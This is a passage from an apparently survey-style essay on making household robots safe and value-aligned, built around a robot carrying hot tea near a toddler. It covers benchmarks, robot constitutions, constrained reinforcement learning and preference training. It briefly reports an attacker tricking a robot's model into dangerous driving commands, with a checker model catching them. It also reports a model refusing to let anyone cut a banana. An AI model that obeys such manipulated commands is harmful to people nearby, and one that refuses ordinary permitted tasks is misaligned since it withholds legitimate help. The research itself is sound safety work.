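The main reported result, 84.3 per cent in the last row, averages the normal and adversarial runs. Most of the improvement over having no constitution comes from the adversarial run, where the model without a constitution had been told to give wrong answers and had no other text to follow. In the normal run, the best constitution in the table improved on no constitution by only about four percentage points. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the model without a constitution had no rules to check for violations. It had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is a more ambiguous question. The 84.3 per cent is also the best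 of 339 results on the same benchmark, so luck may account for part of it.

Very short texts did well in the normal run. "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent, which Sermanet and colleagues attribute more to the model's own judgement than to those three words. Longer and more specific rules helped when that judgement was compromised, since a model can apply "do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of goodness. But the best constitution is as long as a short book, so few households would read it, and one of the main reasons for writing values down was to let people read them. A generated constitution of 32 rules and 12,545 characters scored nearly as well as the best one, averaging 82.3 per cent.

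Amendment did not always help, and it lowered the Three Laws' score. On the injury questions alone, six generated rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent, while the Three Laws lowered it to 87.6. That part of the benchmark has only 163 human labels, so the gain from the six rules is roughly eight answers.

Sermanet and colleagues also had a model join video calls and judge spoken instructions from the camera feed. Asked about using a knife on whatever was on the chopping board, it correctly approved when the board held a banana and objected when the board held a hand. In another session it refused to let anyone cut the banana, citing a rule about fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, because it counted the egg as a living thing. They regard the refusal to cut the banana as a failure of common sense, but not the objection to cutting the egg, since people disagree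 about using animals for food.

### Later versions of ASIMOV

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. The first contains 319 text scenarios in which a model has to identify the likely injury from four options and say whether an action would eliminate, reduce or increase the risk. The second uses 287 generated videos, each five to ten seconds long, in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. The third gives the model the physical limits of a particular robot and counts how often the model's answers break them.

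*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, identifies three gaps in the results. Models understood danger better from text than from video, none reasoned adequately about the constraints of a specific robot body, and small models that can run on a robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. All three gaps would affect a home robot whose on-board model has to judge from live video whether its arm can carry hot tea past a toddler.

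Google reports progress since then. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for reasoning about physical scenes. A vendor's blog post, Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, reports gains over Gemini 3.0 Flash on injury-based tasks of 6 per cent for text and 10 per cent for video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims that the next model is the company's safest, with significant gains in following safety instructions and on a human-proximity benchmark. These are a developer's claims about its own products. *ARC* reports that a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, was released with Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. It objects that the test validates a model under test conditions but does not settle what a given robot is authorised to do at a given site.

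Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests based on rule-following and binary judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands a hazard. Their alternative has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about longer sequences. The tea scene shows a related limitation. Almost everyone would agree that the robot should bring the tea, so asking whether the instruction is undesirable does little to determine how the robot should act. It has to choose among several acceptable ways of bringing the tea, which requires weighing one value against another.

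### From abstract values to a plan

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built a system for this kind of weighing. In ValuePlanner, a language model decides what is worth doing and a conventional planning program works out how to do it. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, some of which support each other and some of which conflict. Zhang and colleagues reduce the ten to seven for household use, including achievement, pleasure and keeping the home in order. Each agent has a "persona", a fixed list of weights w that says how much each value matters to it. The agent tries to maximise

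ΔV(τ) = Σₜ wᵀ ΔVₜ,

where τ is its whole sequence of actions and ΔVₜ lists how much step t contributed to each value. For example, if tidying a shelf adds 3 to order and nothing else, an agent that gives order a weight of 0.8 counts it as 2.4.

The language model proposes a series of subgoals, then, in response to a second prompt, criticizes the series and looks for a better one. This repeats for up to four rounds. Each subgoal is a fact that should become true, such as "the cup is filled with liquid". The planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that makes it true. If no such sequence exists, the program reports this and the language model revises the subgoal. After each success, the model also reviews the remaining subgoals, so that an agent already at the fridge can fetch the milk it will need later.

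Zhang and colleagues tested ValuePlanner in TongSim, a simulated household. They ran each of five personas twice, once starting rested and once starting exhausted. They compared ValuePlanner with four other language-model agents: ReAct, which decides one step at a time; Reflexion, which revises its behaviour after verbal feedback; Plan-and-Solve, which fixes a plan at the start; and D2A, which acts on simulated desires.

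| Method | Value gained | Match with persona | Kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.6 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.5 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.8 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.9 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.1 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

ValuePlanner gained the most value and showed the most varied behaviour, but it matched its persona no better than the simplest baseline did. Most of its lead came from the critic, without which it scored 12.4. Reviewing the plan after each step reduced execution failures from 5.1 to 3.0 per cent, although the value score was slightly higher without these reviews, at 18.3. A language model produced the scores in the first two columns. In a study, 13 participants judged which behaviour served a value better, and their judgements correlated strongly with the model's.

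The main obstacle to using ValuePlanner in the tea scene is that the values belong to the agent. The agent lives alone in a simulated home, where it gets hungry and tired and decides how to spend its time. Because it has nobody else to care for, Zhang and colleagues merged Schwartz's value of caring for others with rule-following to form one value, looking after the home. They also dropped universalism, which covers concern for everyone's welfare. A developer would have to restore both caring for others and universalism before the planner would consider the welfare of the toddler or the grandparent. Even then, a weighted sum would allow a large enough gain in convenience to outweigh a child's safety.

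The subgoals are also too coarse to express some values. They describe lasting results and exclude passing states such as where the agent is. "The tea is on the high shelf beside the grandparent" is a valid subgoal, but "the cup never passes over the toddler" is not, because it describes the cup's path.

### When values conflict

Now suppose the people in the tea household disagree. The adult, who is working in the next room, wants reassurance and asks the robot to stay until the cup is empty, then report how the grandparent seems. The grandparent wants the robot to put the tea down, leave and tell nobody anything.

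A 64-line constitution that Sermanet and colleagues generated makes the conflict between the grandparent and the adult visible but does not resolve it. Its rules about respecting privacy and obtaining consent favour the grandparent, while those about following instructions and communicating concerns favour the adult. Its first rule gives priority to people's safety and well-being, which could mean company or solitude.

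In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested how models choose in such cases. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. A robot could mop the floor, which serves physical safety, or try to comfort her. Neither choice is simply correct. The first version of the benchmark, from June 2026, had about 10,000 scenes, and the version presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, offered two actions per scene. The revised version has 8,707 scenes and 59,612 actions, about seven per scene.

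To generate a scene, Han and colleagues sample a person from the World Values Survey, which supplies details such as country, age, health and household size. They add one of ten room types and one of five times of day. A language model then writes a situation in which a household robot has to make a decision, and lists everyone the decision affects. For each situation, a model proposes 17 actions, each meant to serve a different value from two existing lists by human–robot interaction researchers. It also writes each affected person's first-person reaction to every action, and another prompt extracts from these reactions the value that each action puts first. Finally, an image generator draws the scene from the robot's point of view.

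A language model checked the results at each stage. It assessed whether scenes were realistic and coherent, whether the robot could carry out the actions without being reckless, whether the reactions supported the extracted values, and whether the picture matched the story. These automated checks reduced 16,000 scenes to 10,073. One researcher then inspected every remaining picture and removed another 1,366, mostly for flaws such as malformed bodies and impossible objects.

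### Which values models put first

Ten models that take images and text, all of them in use among robotics researchers, chose the action they considered most appropriate in each scene. They did this five times, with the actions in a different order each time. Han and colleagues treated every choice as a set of contests, in which the value behind the chosen action beat the values behind the others. They then gave each value i a strength wᵢ, such that

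P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

The models were consistently strong on safety and on accommodation, which means fitting in with what people are doing. Many were weak on privacy and the protection of sensitive information. If staying with the grandparent counts as safety and leaving counts as privacy, a robot running on one of these models would tend to side with the adult before anyone in the house had expressed a view.

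The household could try to correct this by instructing the robot to put privacy first. Han and colleagues tested this kind of instruction by telling the models which value to prioritise. The models chose a matching action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when told to prioritise the value they already favoured in that scene, but 13 to 25 per cent of the time when told to prioritise a different one. In the second case, six of the ten models did worse than random choice, which would have matched about 20 per cent of the time.

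One possible explanation is that the models did not recognise which action served which value. Han and colleagues tested this by asking the models to name the value behind each action. Models that answered correctly followed the instruction somewhat more often, but still only 16 to 29 per cent of the time. Describing the value in terms of the scene, for instance as "gentle deference to support elderly independence", raised the range slightly, to 16–31 per cent.

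Fine-tuning on part of the benchmark helped much more. It raised the share of test scenes in which a two-billion-parameter model followed conflicting instructions from 18 to 78 per cent. The model's accuracy on a separate set of questions about values, unrelated to robots, rose from 48 to 53.5 per cent. The failure therefore seems correctable in scenes that resemble the training data, but the improvement carries over only weakly to other material.

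Most of the ten models are small, with two to eight billion parameters. Han and colleagues deliberately left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, and they left out Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 because of cost and rate limits. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the largest models would do.

The scenes are also limited because models generated both the situations and the feelings of the people in them, so no real person reacted to the actions. Han and colleagues used five models from three families to reduce bias, and compared the automated checks with their own judgements on about 100 samples per stage. Agreement on the overall decision to accept or reject a scene was moderate, with an F1 score of 0.68 out of 1. One researcher inspected 10,073 pictures in about 30 hours, or about 11 seconds each.

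Labeling each action with a single leading value is another simplification. Knocking on the grandparent's door and asking if all is well serves both safety and consideration, and a model that picks this action for one of those values may be marked wrong because the action is labeled with the other. This probably doesn't explain most of the failures, since the fine-tuned model learned to predict the labels fairly well.

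The benchmark also makes conflicts milder than they can be in a home. It excludes reckless actions, so even a model that gives safety a low priority can choose only reasonably safe ones. About 61 per cent of the pictures show only one person, and fewer than 6 per cent show three or more. The models choose from a written list and no robot carries out the choice, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the same priorities would appear in a robot's movements.

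### Four ways to settle the tea dispute

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with the standards of its role, which could answer the question without deciding whose values win. A good care worker who brought the tea would not report private remarks to relatives, but would call for help if the grandparent collapsed. The robot could follow the same norm, and the adult would know in advance what its silence meant. This works only if everyone agrees on the role. The adult may have bought the robot to watch over the grandparent, while the grandparent thinks of it as a waiter. *RoleConflictBench*, by Shin, Song and colleagues, tests how language models handle such clashes between roles, using the urgency of the situation as an objective basis for judging their answers. Urgency settles what the robot should do if the grandparent collapses, but not what it should do when nothing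 is urgent.

Another option is to combine people's values. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that people could vote on which instructions are undesirable, and developers could use the votes to choose a constitution. They add that the voters would have to represent the people the robot will serve, since a factory and a hospital need different rules. Voting may work for a hospital with hundreds of patients and staff, but in the tea household the toddler cannot vote, so the adult and the grandparent would tie.

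The robot could instead ask both of them to score each option from 0 to 10. With the invented scores below, the outcome depends on how the robot combines them.

| Option | Grandparent | Adult | Total | Lower of the two | Total, grandparent counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the tea and go | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Leave the tea and ask what it may tell the adult | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 17 |
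| Stay and report | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 14 |

If the robot adds the scores, it stays. If it chooses the option that is best for whoever is least satisfied, it asks. If it counts the grandparent's scores twice, because it is the grandparent's own tea break, it leaves. Each method is reasonable, and choosing between them is a judgement about values. Adding scores also assumes that a 6 means the same to both people, and it rewards exaggeration. If the grandparent lowered the score for "stay and report" from 2 to 0, that option's total would fall to 10, and the robot would ask instead.

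A household could agree on settings in advance instead of repeating this calculation for every cup of tea. Sermanet and colleagues intend people to review and edit a constitution before using it. One of their generated rules barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would severely limit a home robot but might suit a healthcare facility. The grandparent could set the rules for their own room, and the adult could set those for the kitchen. The household can then argue at a calmer time, though whoever controls the settings can still get their way. The robot's model also has to follow the settings, and the models that Han and colleagues tested mostly failed to follow instructions that went against their defaults.

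Fine-tuning a model to follow such settings creates the opposite risk. A robot that reliably puts privacy first when the grandparent asks might also put speed first when the adult is late, even with the toddler on the floor. This risk is a reason to have some rules that no user can override. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that rules with very high agreement across places and cultures could form a universal base, with the rest left to local choice. Keeping hot drinks out of a toddler's reach is a plausible candidate. A rule against harming living things may be too broad, since it could be read to forbid cooking eggs.

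Fixed rules can also conflict with each other. In *Runaround*, the 1942 story that introduced the Three Laws, a robot is ordered to fetch fuel from a place that is dangerous to it. The law of obedience requires it to approach, but the law of self-preservation requires it to retreat, so it runs in circles. A tea robot with one rule against moving near a child and another against leaving a hot drink within a child's reach could get stuck in the same way when the toddler sits down beside the cup.

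A rule that users cannot override also needs protection from tampering and from a misled model. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every command against the constitution before the robot carries it out. They did not build it, but they tested the checking step on seven driving scenes in which an attacker had tricked the main model into issuing a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. The checking model caught five of the seven without a constitution. It caught all seven with some constitutions, but also with none when the prompt told it to reason step by step and treat the scene as real. Because all seven commands were dangerous, a checker that refused every command would also have scored seven out of seven.

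The checker also depends on what it can perceive. Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot told to deliver a cake that is really a bomb, and point out that no constitution can help if the model has only the text. The same applies to the tea if the camera does not show that the toddler has learned to climb onto the chair beside the table.

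## The third approach: train the robot's behaviour under safety constraints

A rule about hot drinks protects the toddler only if it changes how the robot's arm and wheels move. Most VLAs learn their movements by imitating demonstrations, and developers usually judge them by whether they finish the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated runs of existing VLAs for violations during the task, such as tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees or pushing aside an unrelated object. Fifteen policies succeeded in over 90 per cent of tabletop tasks, yet each broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. Fan and colleagues point out that neither the training nor the usual tests penalise an unsafe route to the goal.

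Researchers who take the third approach make safety part of the robot's training. Many of them keep safety separate from the task score, unlike ValuePlanner, which adds all its values into one weighted sum. They set a safety limit, and the robot looks for the most successful behaviour that stays within it.

### A limit instead of a price

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It gives the robot a cost signal as well as a reward, and the training problem is to

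maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

J_r(π) and J_c(π) are the average total reward and average total cost under policy π, and d is the limit on the latter. A designer can include several costs, each with its own limit.

Training algorithms usually handle the limit by turning it into an adjustable price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d).

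The algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight λ and updating that weight by λ ← λ + α · (J_c(π) − d), where α is a small step size and λ never falls below zero. The weight rises while the robot exceeds the limit d and falls while the robot is below it.

Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever the hot cup passes within the toddler's reach. A fast carry earns a reward of 10 and has an expected cost of 0.4. A slow carry earns 7 and has an expected cost of 0.05. The limit is 0.1. Always going fast breaks the limit, and always going slowly leaves some of it unused, so the best policy mixes the two. If p is the share of fast carries, then

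0.4p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.1, which gives p = 1/7.

The robot goes fast in one delivery out of seven and earns about 7.43 on average. The multiplier settles at λ = (10 − 7) / (0.4 − 0.05) = 3/0.35 ≈ 8.6, where both carries are equally attractive.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but would have to guess its size. At a penalty of 8 per unit of cost, the fast carry is worth 6.8 and the slow one 6.6, so the robot always goes fast and incurs four times the permitted cost. At 9, it always goes slowly. If the adult is in a hurry and the reward for a fast carry rises to 12, a penalty of 9 is too small and the robot goes fast every time. Under the constraint, the multiplier would rise to about 14.3 and the share of fast carries would stay at one in seven.

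The one fast delivery in seven still puts the toddler at risk. Over 70 deliveries, the robot makes about four close passes in 10 fast carries and about three in 60 slow ones. The constraint limits only the average number of close passes per delivery, so slow deliveries can offset fast ones without making them any safer. If the toddler is home for only a quarter of deliveries, and no close passes can happen otherwise, a robot that always goes fast averages exactly 0.1 close passes per delivery. It meets the limit even though it carries the tea past the toddler at full speed every time the toddler is there.

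### Limits that hold on every run

One remedy is to limit the cost at every step instead of the average total, so that c(s, a) ≤ d for each state s and action a. A cap on the cup's speed near the toddler would rule out the fast carry whenever the toddler is close to the route. If the toddler were always there, this would reduce the robot's average reward from 7.43 to 7, which seems a small loss.

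Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, known as conditional value at risk. If a delivery includes at most one close pass, the worst tenth of runs under the mixed policy have an average cost of 1, because a tenth of deliveries include a close pass. If the robot always goes slowly, only half of the worst tenth include one, so their average cost is 0.5. A limit of 0.5 on the worst tenth would therefore forbid any fast carries. However, measuring rare runs takes a lot of data.

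A step can also be harmless in itself but make a later violation unavoidable. A robot moving at full speed a metre from the child has not touched anyone, but it may be unable to stop in time. Reachability analysis identifies the states from which the robot can still avoid a violation. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate this safe region from camera images. The policy is trained to maximise reward inside the region and to focus on recovery near its edge, so the two goals do not constantly compete. A vision-language model scores the images for safety, so people do not have to label every step. Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports 57 per cent lower safety costs on average and a success rate 0.13 higher than that of SafeVLA, the best-known method based on a Lagrange multiplier.

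A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes while the robot is running, and intervenes if the action is unsafe. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) lists three designs: masking, which lets the policy choose only from safe actions; replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for a safe one; and projection, which changes an unsafe action to a safe one close to it.

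Many projection filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −κ · h,

where κ is a positive constant. In the tea scene, let h be the distance between cup and toddler minus half a metre, and let κ be 1 per second. At 1.5 metres, the gap may close at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.7 metres, it may close at only 0.2 metres per second. If the toddler is crawling towards the robot at 0.3 metres per second at that point, the robot has to back away at 0.1.

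*VLSA* (2025) adds a safety layer to a VLA without retraining it. The paper argues that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and leaves the robot dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs, whereas a filter can enforce an explicit boundary. But the guarantee depends on accurate measurement, so it fails if the cameras lose track of the toddler. The filter also does not stop the robot from setting the cup down on a low table while the toddler is across the room.

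### SafeVLA: constraints on movement

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe their work as the first systematic attempt to build explicit safety constraints into VLAs through constrained reinforcement learning. They started with SPOC, a model that had learned to act in simulated homes by imitating experts, and trained it further on three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one from another place. The scenes came from 150,000 generated interiors, with a library of 800,000 3D objects.

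A program added a cost of 1 each time the robot ran into one of five hazards:

- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
- hitting something it had seen earlier but could no longer see
- damaging fragile items around the target
- dislodging a precarious object, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20 per cent of the cost incurred by FLaRe, an existing method that trains VLAs for task success alone. They also tested a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average cost per run.

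| Training | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| Success only (FLaRe) | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Compared with FLaRe, SafeVLA cut the total cost across the three tasks by 84 per cent and succeeded slightly more often in each. The fixed penalty reduced violations in two tasks but lowered success in both, and it did not make the picking-up task any safer. In a further comparison, the adjustable multiplier achieved a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same limit, as we would expect from the tea arithmetic.

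Fetching is the task closest to bringing tea, and SafeVLA still incurred a safety cost of about eight per attempt. This is not a failure of the algorithm, because the limit was a fifth of FLaRe's cost, or nearly nine.

The hazards also have to appear in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without them, the safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty, and success fell to 64.5 per cent. None of SafeVLA's five hazards involves a person, and by the same logic, a robot that never meets a small child in training has no reason to learn caution around one.

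Collisions with objects that had gone out of view made up more than half of the remaining safety cost, even though the model's input covers up to 100 past steps. Even a policy with some memory may therefore have difficulty with the toddler who crawls behind the sofa.

The most encouraging result comes from tasks that Zhang and colleagues made practically impossible. FLaRe kept moving and colliding, with an average cost of 72, while SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously and then stop, with a cost of 2.2. They also report that SafeVLA eliminated runs with a cost above 10, but this can hardly apply to fetching, where the average was already 8. Changing the colours in the scenes raised the cost of fetching to 15. On a real two-armed robot, the policy avoided obstacles while picking things up, much as it had in simulation, although this test was more a demonstration than a measurement.

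### Safe-BeAl: constraints on the plan

A robot with a separate planner can go wrong before it moves. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, present Safe-BeAl, which tests and trains language models that write household plans as lists of actions. A plan a₁, …, aₙ is safe only if every action is safe in the state where it happens and the final state is safe too:

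safe(plan) = c_proc(a₁, s₀) ∧ … ∧ c_proc(aₙ, sₙ₋₁) ∧ c_term(sₙ).

Pouring cleaner directly onto the floor breaks a process constraint, c_proc, because someone could slip. Cooking a meal and leaving the stove on breaks the termination constraint, c_term, although each step was fine when the robot took it. The models broke termination constraints far more often than process constraints. A termination constraint would also prohibit a tea robot from leaving the cup on a low table after driving carefully, which a limit on speed or distance would allow.

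Huang and colleagues generated 2,027 hazardous tasks in eight categories, including fire, falls and poisoning. For variety, they had language models play roles such as firefighters and parents and talk to each other. For training, they took safe plans from an existing collection of household activities and had a language model rewrite each one into a hazardous plan that a robot could still execute. People then removed the poor examples. Training makes the planner more likely to write the safe plan than the unsafe one. It gives less weight to the opening steps that the two plans share, because the unsafe step usually comes later.

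In VirtualHome, a simulated household, 96.5 per cent of the safety-trained Llama-3-8B's plans were safe, compared with 87.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Task success was nearly the same, at 69.4 and 69.9 per cent. The reported improvement of 8.55 to 15.22 percentage points over GPT-4, a much larger but now old model, counts only plans that completed the task. On the 2,027 hazardous tasks, 86.0 per cent of the safety-trained model's plans were safe, about three points more than for the better GPT-4 planner.

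Huang and colleagues define safety through constraints, but they train the planner on comparisons and don't set a limit it must meet. One plan in seven on the hazardous tasks was still unsafe. The planner also takes only text as input, so a person or another system has to mention the toddler in that text.

### Training on pairs of movements

The same technique works on movements. A developer needs two recordings of the robot attempting the same task from the same starting point, and a judgement about which is better. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, were early to apply this to VLAs. If ζ_w is the better sequence of observations and actions and ζ_l the worse one, training minimises

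−log σ( β · [ log π(ζ_w)/π_ref(ζ_w) − log π(ζ_l)/π_ref(ζ_l) ] ).

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the original policy, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The parameter β controls how close π stays to π_ref. The loss falls as the better sequence becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the original policy. The method needs no separate reward function.

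People rarely have time to compare thousands of robot movements, so *GRAPE* automates the judgement. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and marks key points, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage. The ranking combines these costs with task success and the policy's own probability for the movement. By changing the thresholds, developers can make the ranking favour safety, efficiency or task completion. On a real robot, the results were:

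| Training | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| Preferences for efficiency | 58.5% | 51.7% |
| Preferences for task completion | 38.6% | 58.5% |
| Preferences for safety | 29.8% | 54.3% |

Much of the drop in collisions came from the robot getting better at the task, since training for completion alone cut the collision rate from 53 to 39 per cent. Training for safety cut it by another nine points but lowered the success rate by about four points. Training for efficiency made collisions more common than before, so teaching a robot to hurry could make it less safe.

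Later work follows the same pattern. *SmoothVLA* (2026) also compares whole movements and generates its preferences automatically. Fan and colleagues used their violation scores to build 607 pairs in which both runs completed the task but only one was safe, so a test that recorded only success would have scored them the same. Training π0.5 on these pairs raised its share of safe runs from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, averaged over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent.

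Preference training makes unsafe movements less likely but does not rule them out. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore distinguishes preference training, which shapes the robot's objective, from enforcing hard constraints. Fan and colleagues' trained policy was still unsafe in about 9 per cent of runs. A robot handling hot tea near a toddler would need a filter or some other limit in addition to preference training.

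### Preferences with reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticised preferences for leaving out the reason for a choice. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ask people for both their preferences and their reasons. Their method, DROPJ, first learns a world model, a simulator built from recordings of past behaviour. A person plays in this simulator for a few minutes and can crash without consequences. The person then compares short clips from the session and says whether each preference was about safety.

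The reason changes the number that the reward model learns from. In one setting, an ordinary preference has the label 0.75 and a preference based on safety has the label 1. The label is the probability with which the model should predict the person's choice. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a probability μ corresponds to a reward gap of

ln(μ / (1 − μ)).

A label of 0.75 therefore sets a target gap of about 1.1, while a label of 1 keeps widening the gap for as long as training lasts. An adult who prefers the longer route because the shorter one passes over the child would influence the robot more than an adult who just likes how the longer route looks. Once trained, the agent uses the world model to simulate several courses of action and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

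In experiments with real users, the justifications improved at least the aspects of safety that users had singled out, though sometimes performance or other aspects of safety got worse. The agent was a car in a simulated racing game, where the hazards were grass, potholes and other cars, so the results provide little evidence yet about robots in homes. DROPJ also puts safety back into a single reward, so a strong safety preference penalises violations heavily but does not set a limit on them.

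### Exploring, learning values and working together

Gu and colleagues wanted safe robot learning to cover more than limits on behaviour. Their 2023 framework has three stages, which they compare to the development of a child. In safe exploration, the robot learns about a new environment without damaging itself or anything else. In safety value alignment, it learns what people consider safe and acceptable. In safe collaboration, it works with people on shared goals. At each stage, people should correct the robot and ask about its behaviour, and the robot should ask questions, explain its decisions and perhaps hesitate visibly when it is unsure.

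Researchers have made the most progress on exploration, mainly by moving it into simulation. A robot that learns by trial and error cannot know that an action is destructive until it has tried that action or a similar one. SafeVLA's collisions happened in a simulator, and DROPJ's happened in a learned simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA under constraints inside a video world model that predicts the future safety costs of its actions. These methods do not establish how a robot should explore a particular family's kitchen, and Gu and colleagues warn that simulations inevitably differ from the real world.

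Value alignment is only partly developed. Developers now have several ways to use safety judgements to train robots, but the judgements mostly come from programs and language models rather than people. Even in DROPJ, where people supply the judgements, the agent does not explain itself to them. Some of the reward-learning methods described earlier let the robot ask about what it has not understood, but researchers have mostly developed those methods separately from constrained training.

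This approach is least developed for human-robot collaboration. SafeVLA's hazards are all objects and parts of rooms, and Fan and colleagues describe their scenes as human-free. Gu and colleagues point out that a robot may have to balance the values of several people, and that anyone who trains it may give false safety signals, by mistake or on purpose. The methods in this section mostly assume that these signals are correct.

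### Somebody still has to choose the limits

Constrained training leaves the moral question to whoever sets c and d. They have to decide what counts as harm, how to score it and how much of it to allow, and their choices can be arbitrary. SafeVLA set its limit at a fifth of FLaRe's cost, so it allowed far more violations in fetching than in picking up, only because FLaRe had more violations when fetching. Its costs also ignore severity, so a brush against a door can count as much as a falling knife. Zhang and colleagues chose this for simplicity and because severity depends on the setting. Their method can also use weighted costs, but then someone has to choose the weights.

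Developers can take limits from outside the training process, and a robot constitution could supply them. Fan and colleagues based their thresholds on safety standards, hardware limits and earlier research. They found that moderate changes to the thresholds had little effect on how policies ranked, but did affect the share of runs that counted as unsafe. A tilt limit that suits most objects may also be too generous for a cup of hot tea held above a child, because a spill would be more serious.

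The objection is right, but it applies to every approach in which a robot weighs safety against anything else. A fixed penalty also contains a judgement about acceptable harm, but nobody can read it directly from the penalty. A parent, a manufacturer and a regulator can argue about a limit of "at most one close pass in a hundred deliveries". The multiplier also shows how much reward the robot would gain from a looser limit. At 8.6, raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would gain only 0.086 in reward per delivery, which a family may well decide is not worth the added risk. Separate limits for each person would also stop the robot from offsetting a risk to the toddler with extra comfort for the grandparent.

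A strict limit can be impossible to meet. If the family sets it at 0.04, no mixture of fast and slow carries can meet it, because even the slow carry reaches 0.05. The multiplier keeps rising, and training settles on the slow carry, which still breaks the limit. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the extra risk, find a safer way to carry the cup, or stop the robot from carrying hot tea while the toddler is on the floor.

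## The fourth approach: let person and robot learn about each other

A family deciding whether to let the robot carry hot tea past the toddler needs to know what the robot will do, and constrained training does not give them that information. The developer may have set a strict limit on close passes, but an adult watching the robot cross the room cannot tell whether it slowed down for the child or for the edge of the carpet.

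Reward learning leaves a similar gap. In most methods described earlier, the robot builds a model of the person, but the person never learns what the robot has concluded. The robot that wrongly concluded the adult wanted speed gave no sign of this until it drove past the toddler on Saturday. If it had announced its conclusion on Friday, the adult could have objected.

Researchers taking the fourth approach want people and robots to learn about each other. In *Embodied artificial intelligence as a paradigm shift for human–robot collaboration*, Li and Yang (2026) criticise most systems for treating human behaviour as context, even though the person is also changing. Their editorial contains no data, but an earlier experiment tested part of the idea.

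### A game with three robot scouts

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a browser game in which a player commands three simulated robot scouts. The scouts have to cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles, with four competing goals along the way: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring more of the map and collecting resources. The game shows the player how much each goal matters, as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts cannot see the percentages and start by assuming 25 per cent for each.

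In each round, every scout can propose only one route, which the player accepts or rejects. The scouts then update their estimate and move, so the player cannot steer them by rejecting routes until the right one appears.

The scouts interpret each answer with the Boltzmann formula from reward learning. The formula compares the expected results of plans that include the proposed route with those of plans that leave it out.

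The scouts also treat the player as a teacher. Someone who says they like warm coffee presumably does not mean hot coffee, or they would have said "hot". Similarly, the scouts consider the answers the player could have given, and assume that the player favours the one that brings the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. Suppose a tea robot gives care a weight of 0.5 and proposes a fast route and a detour. If the adult rejects both, the weight rises to 0.6. If the adult rejects the fast route and accepts the detour, it rises to 0.7. So when the adult rejects both, the robot also has reason to think that 0.7 would be too high.

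Yuan and colleagues designed their scouts to propose the routes that seem best so far. If all three routes ignore the suspicious devices, a player who knows that devices matter can see the mistake at once. A robot designed only to gather information would propose the routes it was least sure about, but the researchers decided against this because such proposals make the robot look unreliable and obscure what it currently believes.

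### What the explanations changed

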